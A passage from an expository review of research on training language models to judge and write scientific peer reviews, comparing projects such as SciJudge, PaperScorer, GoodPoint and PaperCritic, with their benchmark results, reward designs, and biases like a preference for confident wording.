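| SciJudge, 30 billion parameters, trained on computer science only | 63.9 | 65.8 | 73.1 |
| SciJudge, 32 billion parameters, trained on computer science only | 78.7 | 76.9 | 83.2 |

The two specialised models are similar in size but come from different model families, and the 30-billion-parameter one uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each word. One lost to Gemini in every unfamiliar field, while the other beat it in all of them. Specialised training can evidently carry over to new fields, but a trainer can't assume it will. On biology papers, training raised the current 30-billion-parameter model's score from 65.0 to 70.6 percent, a gain of only nine pairs out of 160.

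SciJudge also did well at predicting peer-review ratings, although it had learned only from citations. The earlier version of the paper gives 87.7 percent for the 30-billion-parameter model on 611 pairs of ICLR papers. This is far higher than PaperScorer's 68.3 percent, but the test used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of the ratings on which reviewers were confident and agreed. The median difference in rating was 6.1 points, whereas at ICLR in 2025 the average accepted paper was only 1.67 points above the average rejected one.

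PaperScorer's AUC, which is 0.736 on ICLR, is a fairer comparison with SciJudge because it also measures choices between two papers. Most of the remaining difference could come from how far apart the papers in SciJudge's pairs are.

### SciJudge as a reward model

SciJudge is a reward model, meaning its choices can guide the training of another model. The test against GPT-5.4 therefore also compared a reward model trained on preferences with a prompted frontier judge, and the two performed almost equally well.

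Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter version of SciJudge to train a model to propose research ideas, rewarding each idea for how often SciJudge picked it over other ideas from the same prompt. Three frontier models compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training, and chose the trained model's ideas for 81.5 percent of 200 starting papers. The figure was 73.0 percent when a 4-billion-parameter model without SciJudge's training supplied the rewards.

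Training the judge therefore seems to have helped, but most of the improvement occurred without it. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the frontier models were given almost the same question about citations that SciJudge was trained on. The experiment also didn't use a frontier model to supply the rewards, so it can't show whether a specialised judge is better for that purpose.

### Why reinforcement learning failed for PaperScorer

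Konan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which performed much worse than supervised fine-tuning. On ICLR, the text version reached 56.1 percent accuracy with reinforcement learning and 66.0 percent with supervised fine-tuning. The image version reached 55.0 and 68.3 percent, respectively. The two projects differ in several ways that could explain why reinforcement learning worked in only one of them.

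One difference is the clarity of the labels. Tong and colleagues kept a training pair only if the papers were at least 8 citations apart and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. For test pairs, they required a gap of at least 32 citations and 50 percent of the higher count. If each citation were an independent chance event, luck would reverse the order of two papers with expected counts of 20 and 12 about 8 percent of the time. For expected counts of 64 and 32, it would do so less than 0.1 percent of the time. Real citation counts vary more, because early attention attracts more attention, but requiring a large gap still removes many doubtful pairs. PaperScorer's training data includes every borderline decision, and two committees often disagree about those.

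Konan and colleagues suspect that a single noisy verdict is too little feedback for learning long chains of reasoning. However, clearer labels may not be enough. The researchers also tried removing papers from PaperScorer's training data if the decision didn't fit the reviewers' ratings. This helped somewhat on 2025 papers when the training data stopped at 2025, but it gave no consistent gain once the data included 2026. They report this only for supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might have benefited more. The large gaps in SciJudge's test pairs make its scores higher, whatever effect such gaps had on training.

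Learning was also difficult because the untrained model accepted about 99 percent of papers. If each of eight attempts at a paper has a 99 percent chance of being "accept", all eight agree on about 92 percent of papers. On those papers, every attempt gets the same reward for its decision, so the model can learn only the required format, which earned a separate reward. The text version still accepted 93 percent of papers after training.

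Training can correct a model's bad habits, though. In the earlier version of Tong and colleagues' paper, the smallest SciJudge model initially scored 7 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from random answers under the two-order rule, probably because it was choosing by position instead of content. Training raised its score to 72 percent.

SciJudge's training set is about 34 times the size of PaperScorer's ICLR set, and each input is two abstracts instead of a whole paper. The most likely explanation is a combination of clear labels, short inputs and many examples, but neither project varied these one at a time. It would be useful to train a model on ICLR pairs with large rating gaps, using both methods and the same number of examples.

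### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

Specialised training helped less for judging arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) used an expert's ratings of the quality of critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on about 343 of these ratings.

The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers calculate the rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the rating is 6.7. If training used only this average, a model could match an expert's rating of 4.5 by splitting its probability equally between 0, for a worthless critique, and 9, for a perfect one. The researchers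 therefore trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which gives some probability to neighbouring digits and almost none to distant ones.

Error measured how often a model put two critiques in the wrong order, with some mistakes counting more than others. In a small test before training, Qwen's error was 0.108 when it answered with a single digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to reason first, had an error of 0.050. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen's error on all five splits of the data and closed about half the gap to Opus. The trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older frontier model, but did not outperform Opus.

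Longer training might have closed most of the remaining gap. The main runs made three passes through the data. When the researchers extended training to twelve passes on one of the five divisions, using only 262 critiques, results on held-out critiques improved considerably.

| Training | Error on held-out critiques |
|---|---|
| None | 0.111 |
| Three passes | 0.076 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 |

If Opus's error on this division was close to the 0.050 in the small test, the longer run closed about 95 percent of the gap. This single run on one division needs repeating, but it suggests that a few hundred careful ratings can achieve more than the headline result indicates.

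Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model scored 29 percent of the worthless critiques written by language models at 0.9 or higher out of 1, and 10 percent of those written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. It may have learned to give less weight to fluent, confident prose. The gains remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model hadn't merely memorised phrases, although rewording can preserve a confident tone.

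The difference from PaperScorer is plausible. ICLR's decisions reflect the preferences of a particular community, and thousands of examples can teach a small model those preferences. Rating an argument well depends more on following it, and a few hundred examples can't do much to help a model that fails to do so. But this is a guess based on very different experiments, since SciJudge had about 2,000 times as many labels as the conceptual-reasoning judge and the projects used different frontier models.

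The choice of models to compare against limits all three comparisons. Konan and colleagues tested only one large Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, and not Opus 4.8, which beat the trained judge of arguments. None of the three projects tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. PaperScorer has a large enough lead on arXiv that it might still beat these models there, unless that lead comes from revised papers. The leads of 1 to 3 points on ICLR and on SciJudge's citation pairs could easily disappear.

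## Models trained to write reviews

A verdict model chooses between two words, and each paper in its training data is labelled with the committee's choice. A model that writes reviews can produce any text, and it usually has no such label because published reviews rarely show which of their criticisms were right. The earliest of these models imitate whole reviews. Later projects look for signs that a criticism was good, such as the authors' reply, later citations or a separate label for each review point.

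### Imitating whole reviews

For *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and kept about 79,000 whose reviewers had declared high confidence. They used the earliest available version of each paper because later versions often fix the faults that the reviews describe. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to produce each review from the paper's text and the conference's review form.

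They tested it on 400 newer papers. In the table, the error is the distance between a model's rating and the average human rating of the same paper, on a ten-point scale.

| Reviewer | Average rating | Same rating as at least one human reviewer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | – | – |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 55.5% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 23.8% | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 15.5% | 2.77 |
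| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, before training | 8.1 | 14.0% | 2.95 |

Most of OpenReviewer's advantage over GPT-4o comes from matching how harsh human reviewers are on average. GPT-4o's ratings were 2.3 points too high on average, which accounts for nearly all of its error. If the errors follow a bell curve, subtracting 2.3 from every GPT-4o rating would reduce its average error to about 1.0. Giving every paper 5.4, the mean human rating, would also do about as well as OpenReviewer, because the human ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.2, which implies an average distance from the mean of about 0.96. The ratings therefore give little evidence that OpenReviewer can identify which papers deserve harsh reviews.

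GPT-4o judged which of two AI reviews had text closer to the human reviews, and it picked OpenReviewer's over its own 60 percent of the time. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that this test assumes a review is good if it resembles a human one, which may be false.

CycleReviewer and DeepReview also learn from existing reviews. According to Wu and colleagues' survey, CycleReviewer learns to reproduce human reviewers' scores, and its scores then serve as the reward for a second model that writes research papers. DeepReview divides reviewing into three steps: checking novelty, assessing the paper on several dimensions, and checking that the criticisms are reliable.

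How much CycleReviewer and DeepReview gain from their training depends on the comparison. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' ratings with later citations. CycleReviewer and DeepReview both had a rank correlation of about 0.35, better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.16) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.23), but DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, reached 0.75. In PaperScorer's tests, DeepReview predicted ICLR decisions about as well as the best prompted frontier models.

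### Why imitation copies mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning gives false criticisms the same weight as true ones, so a model trained on reviews that contain false criticisms learns to write them too. *ReviewScore* classed about 15 percent of the weaknesses in its sample of reviews as misinformed.

Averaging helps less with written criticisms than with verdicts. Suppose reviewers of 100 similar papers complain 60 times that a comparison with an older method is missing. The comparison really is missing from 30 of these papers, and in the other 30 it is in an appendix that the reviewer skipped. A model that can't find the comparison itself learns only that this complaint is common for such papers. If it always writes the most probable criticism, it will make the complaint about all 100 papers and be right about 30, whereas the reviewers who complained were right half the time. Choosing the most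 probable output made the chess models better than their teachers, but it would make this model worse than the reviewers it learned from.

Some criticisms also depend on knowledge that the paper doesn't contain. A reviewer who writes that someone proved the same theorem in 2019 has presumably seen the earlier proof. A model trained on that sentence learns that reviews contain such claims, whether or not it knows of any earlier proof, so it may invent one when it reviews another paper.

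Novelty is a good test for this problem because judging it requires knowledge of earlier work. For *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference. They gave each model the sentences in which a paper's authors describe what is new, and asked it for praise, neutral remarks and criticism on the paper's novelty. The relevance score measures how closely the answer follows the authors' description. The coverage score is the share of the human reviewers' remarks on novelty for which the model wrote something similar. A third score compares the model's balance of praise, neutral remarks and criticism with the reviewers' balance.

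| Model | Relevance (1–5) | Coverage (0–1) | Match in proportions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3.58 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| SEA-S, trained on reviews | 3.63 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| CycleReviewer, 70 billion | 3.46 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| DeepReview, 14 billion | 2.74 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| OpenReviewer, 8 billion | 2.13 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on reviews helps only marginally. The best review-trained models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on coverage, and several others did worse than a small general-purpose model. This is partly because some review-trained models no longer follow new instructions well. When the prompt included a few examples, OpenReviewer's third score rose from 0.22 to 0.62, although its coverage reached only 0.08.

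The benchmark can't show whether any of these models understand novelty. The models saw only the authors' claims, so they had to rely on memory for earlier work. Human reviewers scored 2.79 on relevance, apparently because repeating what the authors wrote raises the score. A model can also match the reviewers' proportions of praise and criticism even if it praises what they criticised and vice versa. The results do show that training on tens of thousands of reviews can make a model sound like a reviewer without making it much better at a difficult part of reviewing.

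### Authors' replies as labels

If a reviewer points out a real mistake, the authors often admit it. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to split the reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers into points and match each point with the authors' reply. It counted a point as successful if the authors agreed with it and promised to act on it, in a revision or in future work. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the successful points only.

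They continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of reviews and needs no separate reward model. For each pair, let Δ_better and Δ_worse be the amounts by which this stage of training has changed the log-probabilities of the better and the worse review. The loss is

−ln σ(0.1 × (Δ_better − Δ_worse)),

where σ again turns log-odds into a probability. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, and falls as the better review gains on the worse one. In some pairs, the worse review contained more points that the authors had rejected. In others, GPT-5 mini had spoiled a good review in one respect, for example by adding a false claim about the paper or removing every specific detail.

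Mun and colleagues tested the result in two ways. For the first column below, they filtered out low-quality points, then used a separate model to predict whether the reviewed paper's authors would accept and act on each remaining point. The other columns compare the models' points with those that several human reviewers raised and the paper's authors accepted.

| Model | Predicted success | Precision | Recall |
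|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 8.0% | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| GoodPoint, fine-tuning only | 9.2% | 0.138 | 0.112 |
| GoodPoint with DPO | 14.7% | 0.093 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.9% | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 0.130 | 0.165 |

Fine-tuning doubled the small model's precision, to slightly above GPT-5.2's. The frontier models found more of the shared criticisms and scored much higher on predicted success. Thirteen authors who judged AI reviews of their own papers considered 72 percent of Gemini's points valid, compared with 58 percent for GoodPoint with DPO and 42 percent for the untrained model. The difference between GoodPoint and the untrained model could be due to chance, but GoodPoint's points were significantly more specific and helpful.

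Authors are replying to reviewers who can influence whether the paper gets in, so agreeing with a mistaken reviewer may be safer than arguing. Authors will also promise an extra experiment more readily than concede that their main result is wrong, so labels based on their replies probably favour requests that are easy to satisfy. This suspicion fits GoodPoint's finding that when fine-tuning led the model to make new criticisms that the reviewers had not agreed on, the gains were mostly in requests to test on more datasets.

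It is also hard to tell how reliable the labels are. Two annotators agreed on whether the authors had accepted a criticism for 87 percent of 111 points, but their kappa was 0, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance. This can happen when nearly every item has the same label. Mun and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that adjusts for the imbalance, but the sample has too few rejected criticisms to show how well anyone recognises them.

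### Citations as labels

Citations reflect the opinions of many researchers over several years, so they should be less idiosyncratic than the judgements of three or four reviewers. *EchoReview* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) collected the sentences in which later papers cited work accepted at five conferences between 2020 and 2022. GPT-4o picked out the praise and criticism, rewrote them as review comments, and found passages in the cited paper to support each one. Another language model checked the reasoning. This produced 16,306 synthetic reviews, and the researchers used most of them to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

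Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored reviews by this model and several others. The trained model scored highest on comprehensiveness and use of evidence, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but trailed some general-purpose models on consistency. Every review in its training data quotes the paper under review, so the model may have scored well on evidence because it learned to quote, which it could do without making good criticisms.

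Citing authors also know things that a reviewer could not. A paper from 2022 may criticise a method from 2020 because a better one appeared in between. Its authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier work, because this makes their own contribution look larger. The cited papers had all been accepted, so the training data contains no rejected papers.

ReviewGuard uses citation counts instead of citing sentences. Rasool and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reviews and then used reinforcement learning to bring its ratings closer to the papers' later citations. They convert a citation count c to the rating scale by dividing it by 5 and capping the result at 10. For a rating r, the reward is

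10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|,

plus 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and r is at least 7. A rating of 6 for a paper with 20 citations earns 10 − 1.8 × 2 = 6.4.

The reward doesn't depend on the criticisms, so two reviews of the same paper that end with a rating of 6 get the same reward, even if one of them is wrong about everything. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, so the text probably stays fluent, but the reward does nothing to make it more accurate.

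Rasool and colleagues tested the ratings on 1,000 papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.748 without this training and did better on three other measures, though it may have memorised some of the better-known papers.

Other results are hard to reconcile with these. Human ratings averaged 5.32 for the hundred most-cited papers and 5.06 for the hundred least-cited, a much smaller gap than a correlation of 0.49 would normally produce. The researchers also say that the top 12 percent of 2,365 papers, or about 280, had at least 120 citations each, but they report an average of only 47 for the second hundred most-cited papers.

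In the main result, ReviewGuard gave a rating of at least 7 to 10.2 percent of the highly cited rejected papers, compared with 1.8 percent for the human reviewers. But ReviewGuard's ratings averaged almost a point higher than the human ones, and a more generous rater will pass more papers of every kind.

### PaperCritic's labels for individual points

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) judge each criticism directly. They asked seven AI researchers to rate review points and explain their ratings, then derived two definitions from what the highly rated points had in common. A review point is sound if its premises are correct, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. It is substantive if it raises a moderate or significant concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

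For example, a reviewer may correctly observe that a minor table has no error bars. That point is sound but not substantive. Another may write that the test questions leaked into the training data. This point is substantive because a leak would undermine the main result, but it is unsound if the paper describes removing every overlapping question.

The dataset contains 23,215 points about 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62.4 percent of the points, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. Ryu and colleagues left out points that cited other work or did not concern soundness. GPT-5.2 extracted three to six main claims from each paper, along with the evidence for them. GPT-5.4 then scored every point on its soundness, how directly it challenges a main claim, and how seriously it undermines that claim. It rated 27.1 percent of the points as both sound and substantive, 27.9 percent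 as only sound, and 45.0 percent as wrong or too uncertain to count as sound. Nearly all the sound points concerned a main claim, but only about half undermined it seriously enough to count as substantive.

The points that passed both tests became the reference points for each paper. A review's precision and recall are

precision = sound and substantive points in the review / all points in the review

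recall = reference points that the review matches / all reference points.

To match a reference point, the review must make essentially the same criticism and be at least as specific. A criticism that matches no reference point can still count towards precision.

Suppose a paper has six reference points, and a model writes eight points, four of which are sound and substantive. If those four match three reference points, precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is F1. A model that wrote a single sound, substantive point that matched one reference point would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/6, so its F1 would be only 0.29. Using F1 as the reward therefore discourages both long lists of weak complaints and very short, safe reviews.

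Ryu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the sound and substantive points. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, generating six reviews of each paper and using each review's F1 score as its reward. A small reward model assessed soundness, while a larger one assessed substantiveness and matched the points with the references.

The table gives results in percent for 100 held-out papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Each figure is an average over papers, so F1 cannot be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

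| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| After fine-tuning on good points | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 44.4 | 25.0 |

The researchers also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with older methods, such as rewarding reviews that resemble the references. None scored above 23.7.

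PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek is 5.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 12.6, so it could be due to chance. The lead over Opus is 6.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.8. These intervals reflect variation from the choice of test papers but not between training runs, since Ryu and colleagues report a single run.

Which model is more useful also depends on the reader. Opus found almost three quarters of the known serious concerns, while PaperCritic found about half. An author who knows the paper well can dismiss a bad criticism in a minute, and might be happy to read eight points from Opus to find two or three good ones. A conference chair who can't check every point has more reason to care about precision.

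### What each part of the reward contributes

Ryu and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward removed or changed.

| Change to the reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No credit for matching reference points | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check on soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check on substantiveness | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Only matched points count towards precision | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
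| Soundness judged by an untrained model | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |

Without credit for matching references, the model made fewer mistakes but missed almost everything important. Without the soundness check, it covered the references about as well as before, but only 13 percent of its points were good. When the model got credit only for criticisms that someone had already made (fifth row), its precision fell by more than half. A list of known criticisms, such as an answer key built from human reviews, is too incomplete to show which new ones are wrong.

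The soundness judge didn't have to be very accurate. Training it on GPT-5.4's judgements raised the correlation between its scores and GPT-5.4's from −0.06 to only 0.41, but this was enough to raise PaperCritic's precision from 20 to 47 percent. As with noisy labels, the judge's errors can largely cancel out over many points, unless they favour some type of bad criticism.

Models trained to write reviews may favour one type of wording. After reinforcement learning, 72 percent of PaperCritic's points contained the phrase "can you", which had not appeared before. A reviewer who asks for evidence asserts less than one who claims that the evidence is missing, so a judge has less to mark as false. Points with this phrase were sound 15.5 percentage points more often than the others. Part of the improvement in precision may therefore come from more careful wording, which is useful in a reviewer,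 but less so than finding more faults.

A larger version with 8 billion parameters did no better, with an F1 of 34.9, perhaps because it started from a weaker model or because the researchers had tuned its training less. Rewarding each point separately instead of the whole review gave an F1 of 37.1.

### Nature papers, code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues also tested PaperCritic on four kinds of work it had not trained on: papers, code changes, contracts with inserted conflicts, and short stories with a deliberate flaw. The papers come from PeerReview Bench, which Kim and colleagues (2026) built for *On the Limits and Opportunities of AI Reviewers*, a study in which 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The story score is the percentage of stories for which the feedback identified the biggest problem.

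| Test | Qwen3 before training | After fine-tuning | PaperCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-family papers (F1) | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code changes (F1) | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts (F1) | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories (problem found) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 |

Fine-tuning on ICLR points made the model worse on everything except research papers, but reinforcement learning then raised its performance above the original level. The model may have learned a general habit of looking for serious problems and checking them. It may also have learned to write longer and more thorough feedback, which would help with stories because the story test doesn't penalise bad suggestions.

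These tests compare PaperCritic only with its own earlier versions, so they give no reason to prefer it to a frontier model for code or contracts. Its absolute scores on these tests are also low. On code changes, it found 17 percent of the issues human reviewers raised. The result for Nature-family papers is much stronger, though Ryu and colleagues used the first 50 papers in the benchmark and had GPT-5.4 do the grading.

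### How much of PaperCritic is GPT-5.4?

GPT-5.4 selected which points were good enough to train on, was the teacher model for the soundness judge, and graded the main test. PaperCritic could therefore have learned to reproduce GPT-5.4's judgements of criticisms, including its mistakes, and scored well because GPT-5.4 was also the grader. Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's judgements is called distillation, which can be very useful but is different from learning from noisy human judgements.

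The human share of the data is also smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8 percent of the points that passed both tests. These points were both the fine-tuning examples and the references for recall, so PaperCritic mostly learned to find the faults that GPT-5.2 finds. The evaluation includes no OpenAI model, so it can't show whether PaperCritic reviews papers better than the models it learned from.

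Ryu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the results do not merely reflect bias in GPT-5.4's grading. For one of them, they repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave PaperCritic an F1 of 44.4, DeepSeek 33.3 and Opus 33.1. PaperCritic's lead grew from about 6 points with GPT-5.4 to 11 with Gemini, which is good evidence against the idea that GPT-5.4 favoured a model it had helped train. However, Gemini used the same reference points, so it could not correct any bias in which points GPT-5.2 had picked out or GPT-5.4 had approved. Gemini may also share some of GPT-5.4's errors, because AI reviewers often agree with one another more than with people.

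They also compared GPT-5.4's labels with those of three doctoral students on 226 points from seven papers. On whether a point was both sound and substantive, GPT-5.4's labels correlated with each student's at 0.624 on average, and the students' labels correlated with one another at 0.597 on average. GPT-5.4 agreed with a student about as well as another student did. If the students' errors were independent, a perfect judge of what they had in common would have a correlation of √0.597, or 0.77, with each of them, so GPT-5.4 was good but not perfect. All of these figures are uncertain because they come from only seven papers.

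A correlation also can't show whether a judge is too strict, because GPT-5.4 could rank the points much as the students did and still reject far more of them. There is some reason to suspect that it did. Human reviewers wrote 81.1 percent of the unsound points, which implies that between a third and 58 percent of their points failed, depending on whether the uncertain ones count. *ReviewScore*, which Ryu also led, found that only 15.2 percent of weaknesses were misinformed in papers from nearly the same years. The definitions and samples differ, but the gap is large enough that someone should check the human-written points that GPT-5.4 rejected.

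In the third study, seven experts each compared a review by PaperCritic with one by DeepSeek, without knowing which was which. Five preferred PaperCritic's. If the experts had chosen at random, there would have been a 23 percent chance of at least five preferring it. They also chose the best five points from each pair of reviews, and 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic, about as many as one would expect if the two models' points were equally good. Ryu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a 4-billion-parameter model can write reviews that experts find about as useful as those of a much stronger general-purpose model.

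### What human reviews still add

PaperCritic's training data includes points from human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, a frontier model not trained to review. GPT-5.4 labelled about 52 percent of GPT-5.2's points as both sound and substantive, compared with about 12 percent of the human reviewers' points. By these labels, GPT-5.2 made 4.6 good points per paper, while all the human reviewers together made 1.7.

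The comparison is not entirely fair to the human reviewers. GPT-5.4 comes from the same family as GPT-5.2 and may be biased towards its style of argument. GPT-5.2 was prompted to focus on concerns that matter to the main contributions, whereas human reviewers also ask questions, suggest improvements and note small errors. The dataset excludes criticisms that cite other work, although knowledge of the literature is one of the best reasons to ask an expert. A paper's reviewers may also each have stopped after finding one serious fault, since one is enough to reject it.

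Even so, the human reviews would look like weak training examples even if GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected half of their good criticisms. Doubling the human figure would give 24 percent, still less than half of GPT-5.2's. Training on all of these reviews teaches a model mostly wrong or minor criticisms. Filtering them first leaves a smaller but much better set, and a frontier model can add to it cheaply.

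Human reviews may be more valuable for the good points that frontier models miss. Human reviewers wrote about 27 percent of PaperCritic's reference points, and some of these probably describe faults that GPT-5.2 did not find. Rewarding a model for matching them could train it to find faults that another AI would miss. People also wrote the definitions of a good point and did the only check on GPT-5.4's labels that did not depend on another language model. Both tasks took a handful of experts a few hours each, which is far less work than writing thousands of reviews.

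None of PaperCritic's ablations shows how much the human-written points help. A direct test would train one version on GPT-5.2's points alone and another on the full set, then have experts who did not write any of the reviews grade both versions' reviews of new papers. If the two versions find the same faults, the human reviews added little to GPT-5.2's points. If the version trained on the full set finds serious faults that the other misses, even a small supply of good human criticism is worth collecting.

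## Errors that more human judgements do not remove

Averaging keeps the systematic errors that reviewers share, and a model trained on more verdicts learns those errors more thoroughly. Suppose half of all papers are good, half are polished, and polish has nothing to do with quality. Reviewers all prefer polished writing, so they accept papers at these rates:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
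| Good paper | 80% | 45% |
| Bad paper | 55% | 20% |

A single verdict is right 62.5 percent of the time. Suppose a model learns the most common verdict for each of the four kinds of paper.

| Verdicts for each kind of paper | Chance that the model accepts bad polished papers | Model's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 62.5% |
| 25 | 69% | 65% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 50% |

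The first few verdicts help because random errors cancel out. After that, more verdicts only make the model more likely to accept bad polished papers and reject good plain ones. With enough verdicts, it accepts every polished paper and rejects every plain one, which makes it no more accurate than guessing and less accurate than a single reviewer.

A review model copies a bias that its reviewers share. It can also learn a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the verdict without influencing the reviewers. Paper length is a shortcut if experienced teams write better and longer papers but reviewers don't care about length. To tell a bias from a shortcut, a researcher can change only that feature and collect new verdicts from the reviewers and the model. If the reviewers' verdicts change, they have the bias, whereas if only the model's verdict changes, it has learned a shortcut.

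Authors or other models exploit a review model when they change their work to raise its score. A weakness that rarely mattered on ordinary papers can then matter a great deal, because someone is looking for it.

### Confident wording

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers respond to style. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a small experiment in which the same abstracts received lower ratings when written in less native-sounding English. It also cites a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, where submissions from non-English-speaking countries did worse even after the researchers controlled for other differences.

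In their own experiment, the researchers tested AI reviewers on 504 anonymised ICLR papers from 2026, half of which the conference had accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions to keep the content the same. Six general-purpose models then rated each version separately. The researchers prompted these models but did not train them on reviews. The table gives percentages of papers, and a paper counts as accepted if its rating is above 4.5 out of 10.

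| Model | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

All six models rated papers higher when the wording was confident. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly every paper far above the cut-off, so the wording almost never changed their decisions. Noise probably caused many of Gemini's changed decisions, because its repeated ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Claude's had a standard deviation of only 0.49, and it rated the confident versions 0.4 points higher on average.

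The models seem to lower their ratings for cautious wording more than they raise them for confident wording. All six rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above them. But the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, a much bigger change than in the confident versions. A reviewer might also reasonably read a heavily hedged claim as a weaker claim. The content may have changed slightly too, since the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones.

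Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared versions with native-sounding and non-native-sounding English, and found no significant preference in any model. This negative result is fairly convincing because the versions differed enough for a biased model to tell them apart. When three of the models were told to give substantial weight to style, they preferred the native-sounding versions 2.2 to 6.8 times as often.

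Claude's ratings showed the strongest bias towards confident wording, yet they agreed with human reviewers' ratings slightly better than those reviewers agreed with one another. Close agreement with people therefore doesn't rule out a bias, and may even partly result from one that people share. No human reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether people share this bias. It does show that a general-purpose model can have the bias before anyone trains it on reviews. If reviewers have it too, training on their verdicts is unlikely to remove it.

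### Shortcuts that look like judgement

PaperScorer, which learned from human decisions, could predict them partly from a paper's length and appearance. Prompted models also take shortcuts. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) gave models two proposals for the same experiment, one from a published paper and the other a copy with a planted flaw that typically changed about 2 percent of the text. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound proposal in both presentation orders for 77.9 percent of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would score 25 percent. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of single presentations but in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs, so the order often decided its answer.

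The models' explanations for wrong choices suggest subtler shortcuts. One model preferred a proposal that disclosed a small leak of information to one that did not specify its procedure. Another favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice. Good methods are often detailed and conventional, so a model may rely on those features instead of checking whether a particular method works. However, these are selected examples, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice.

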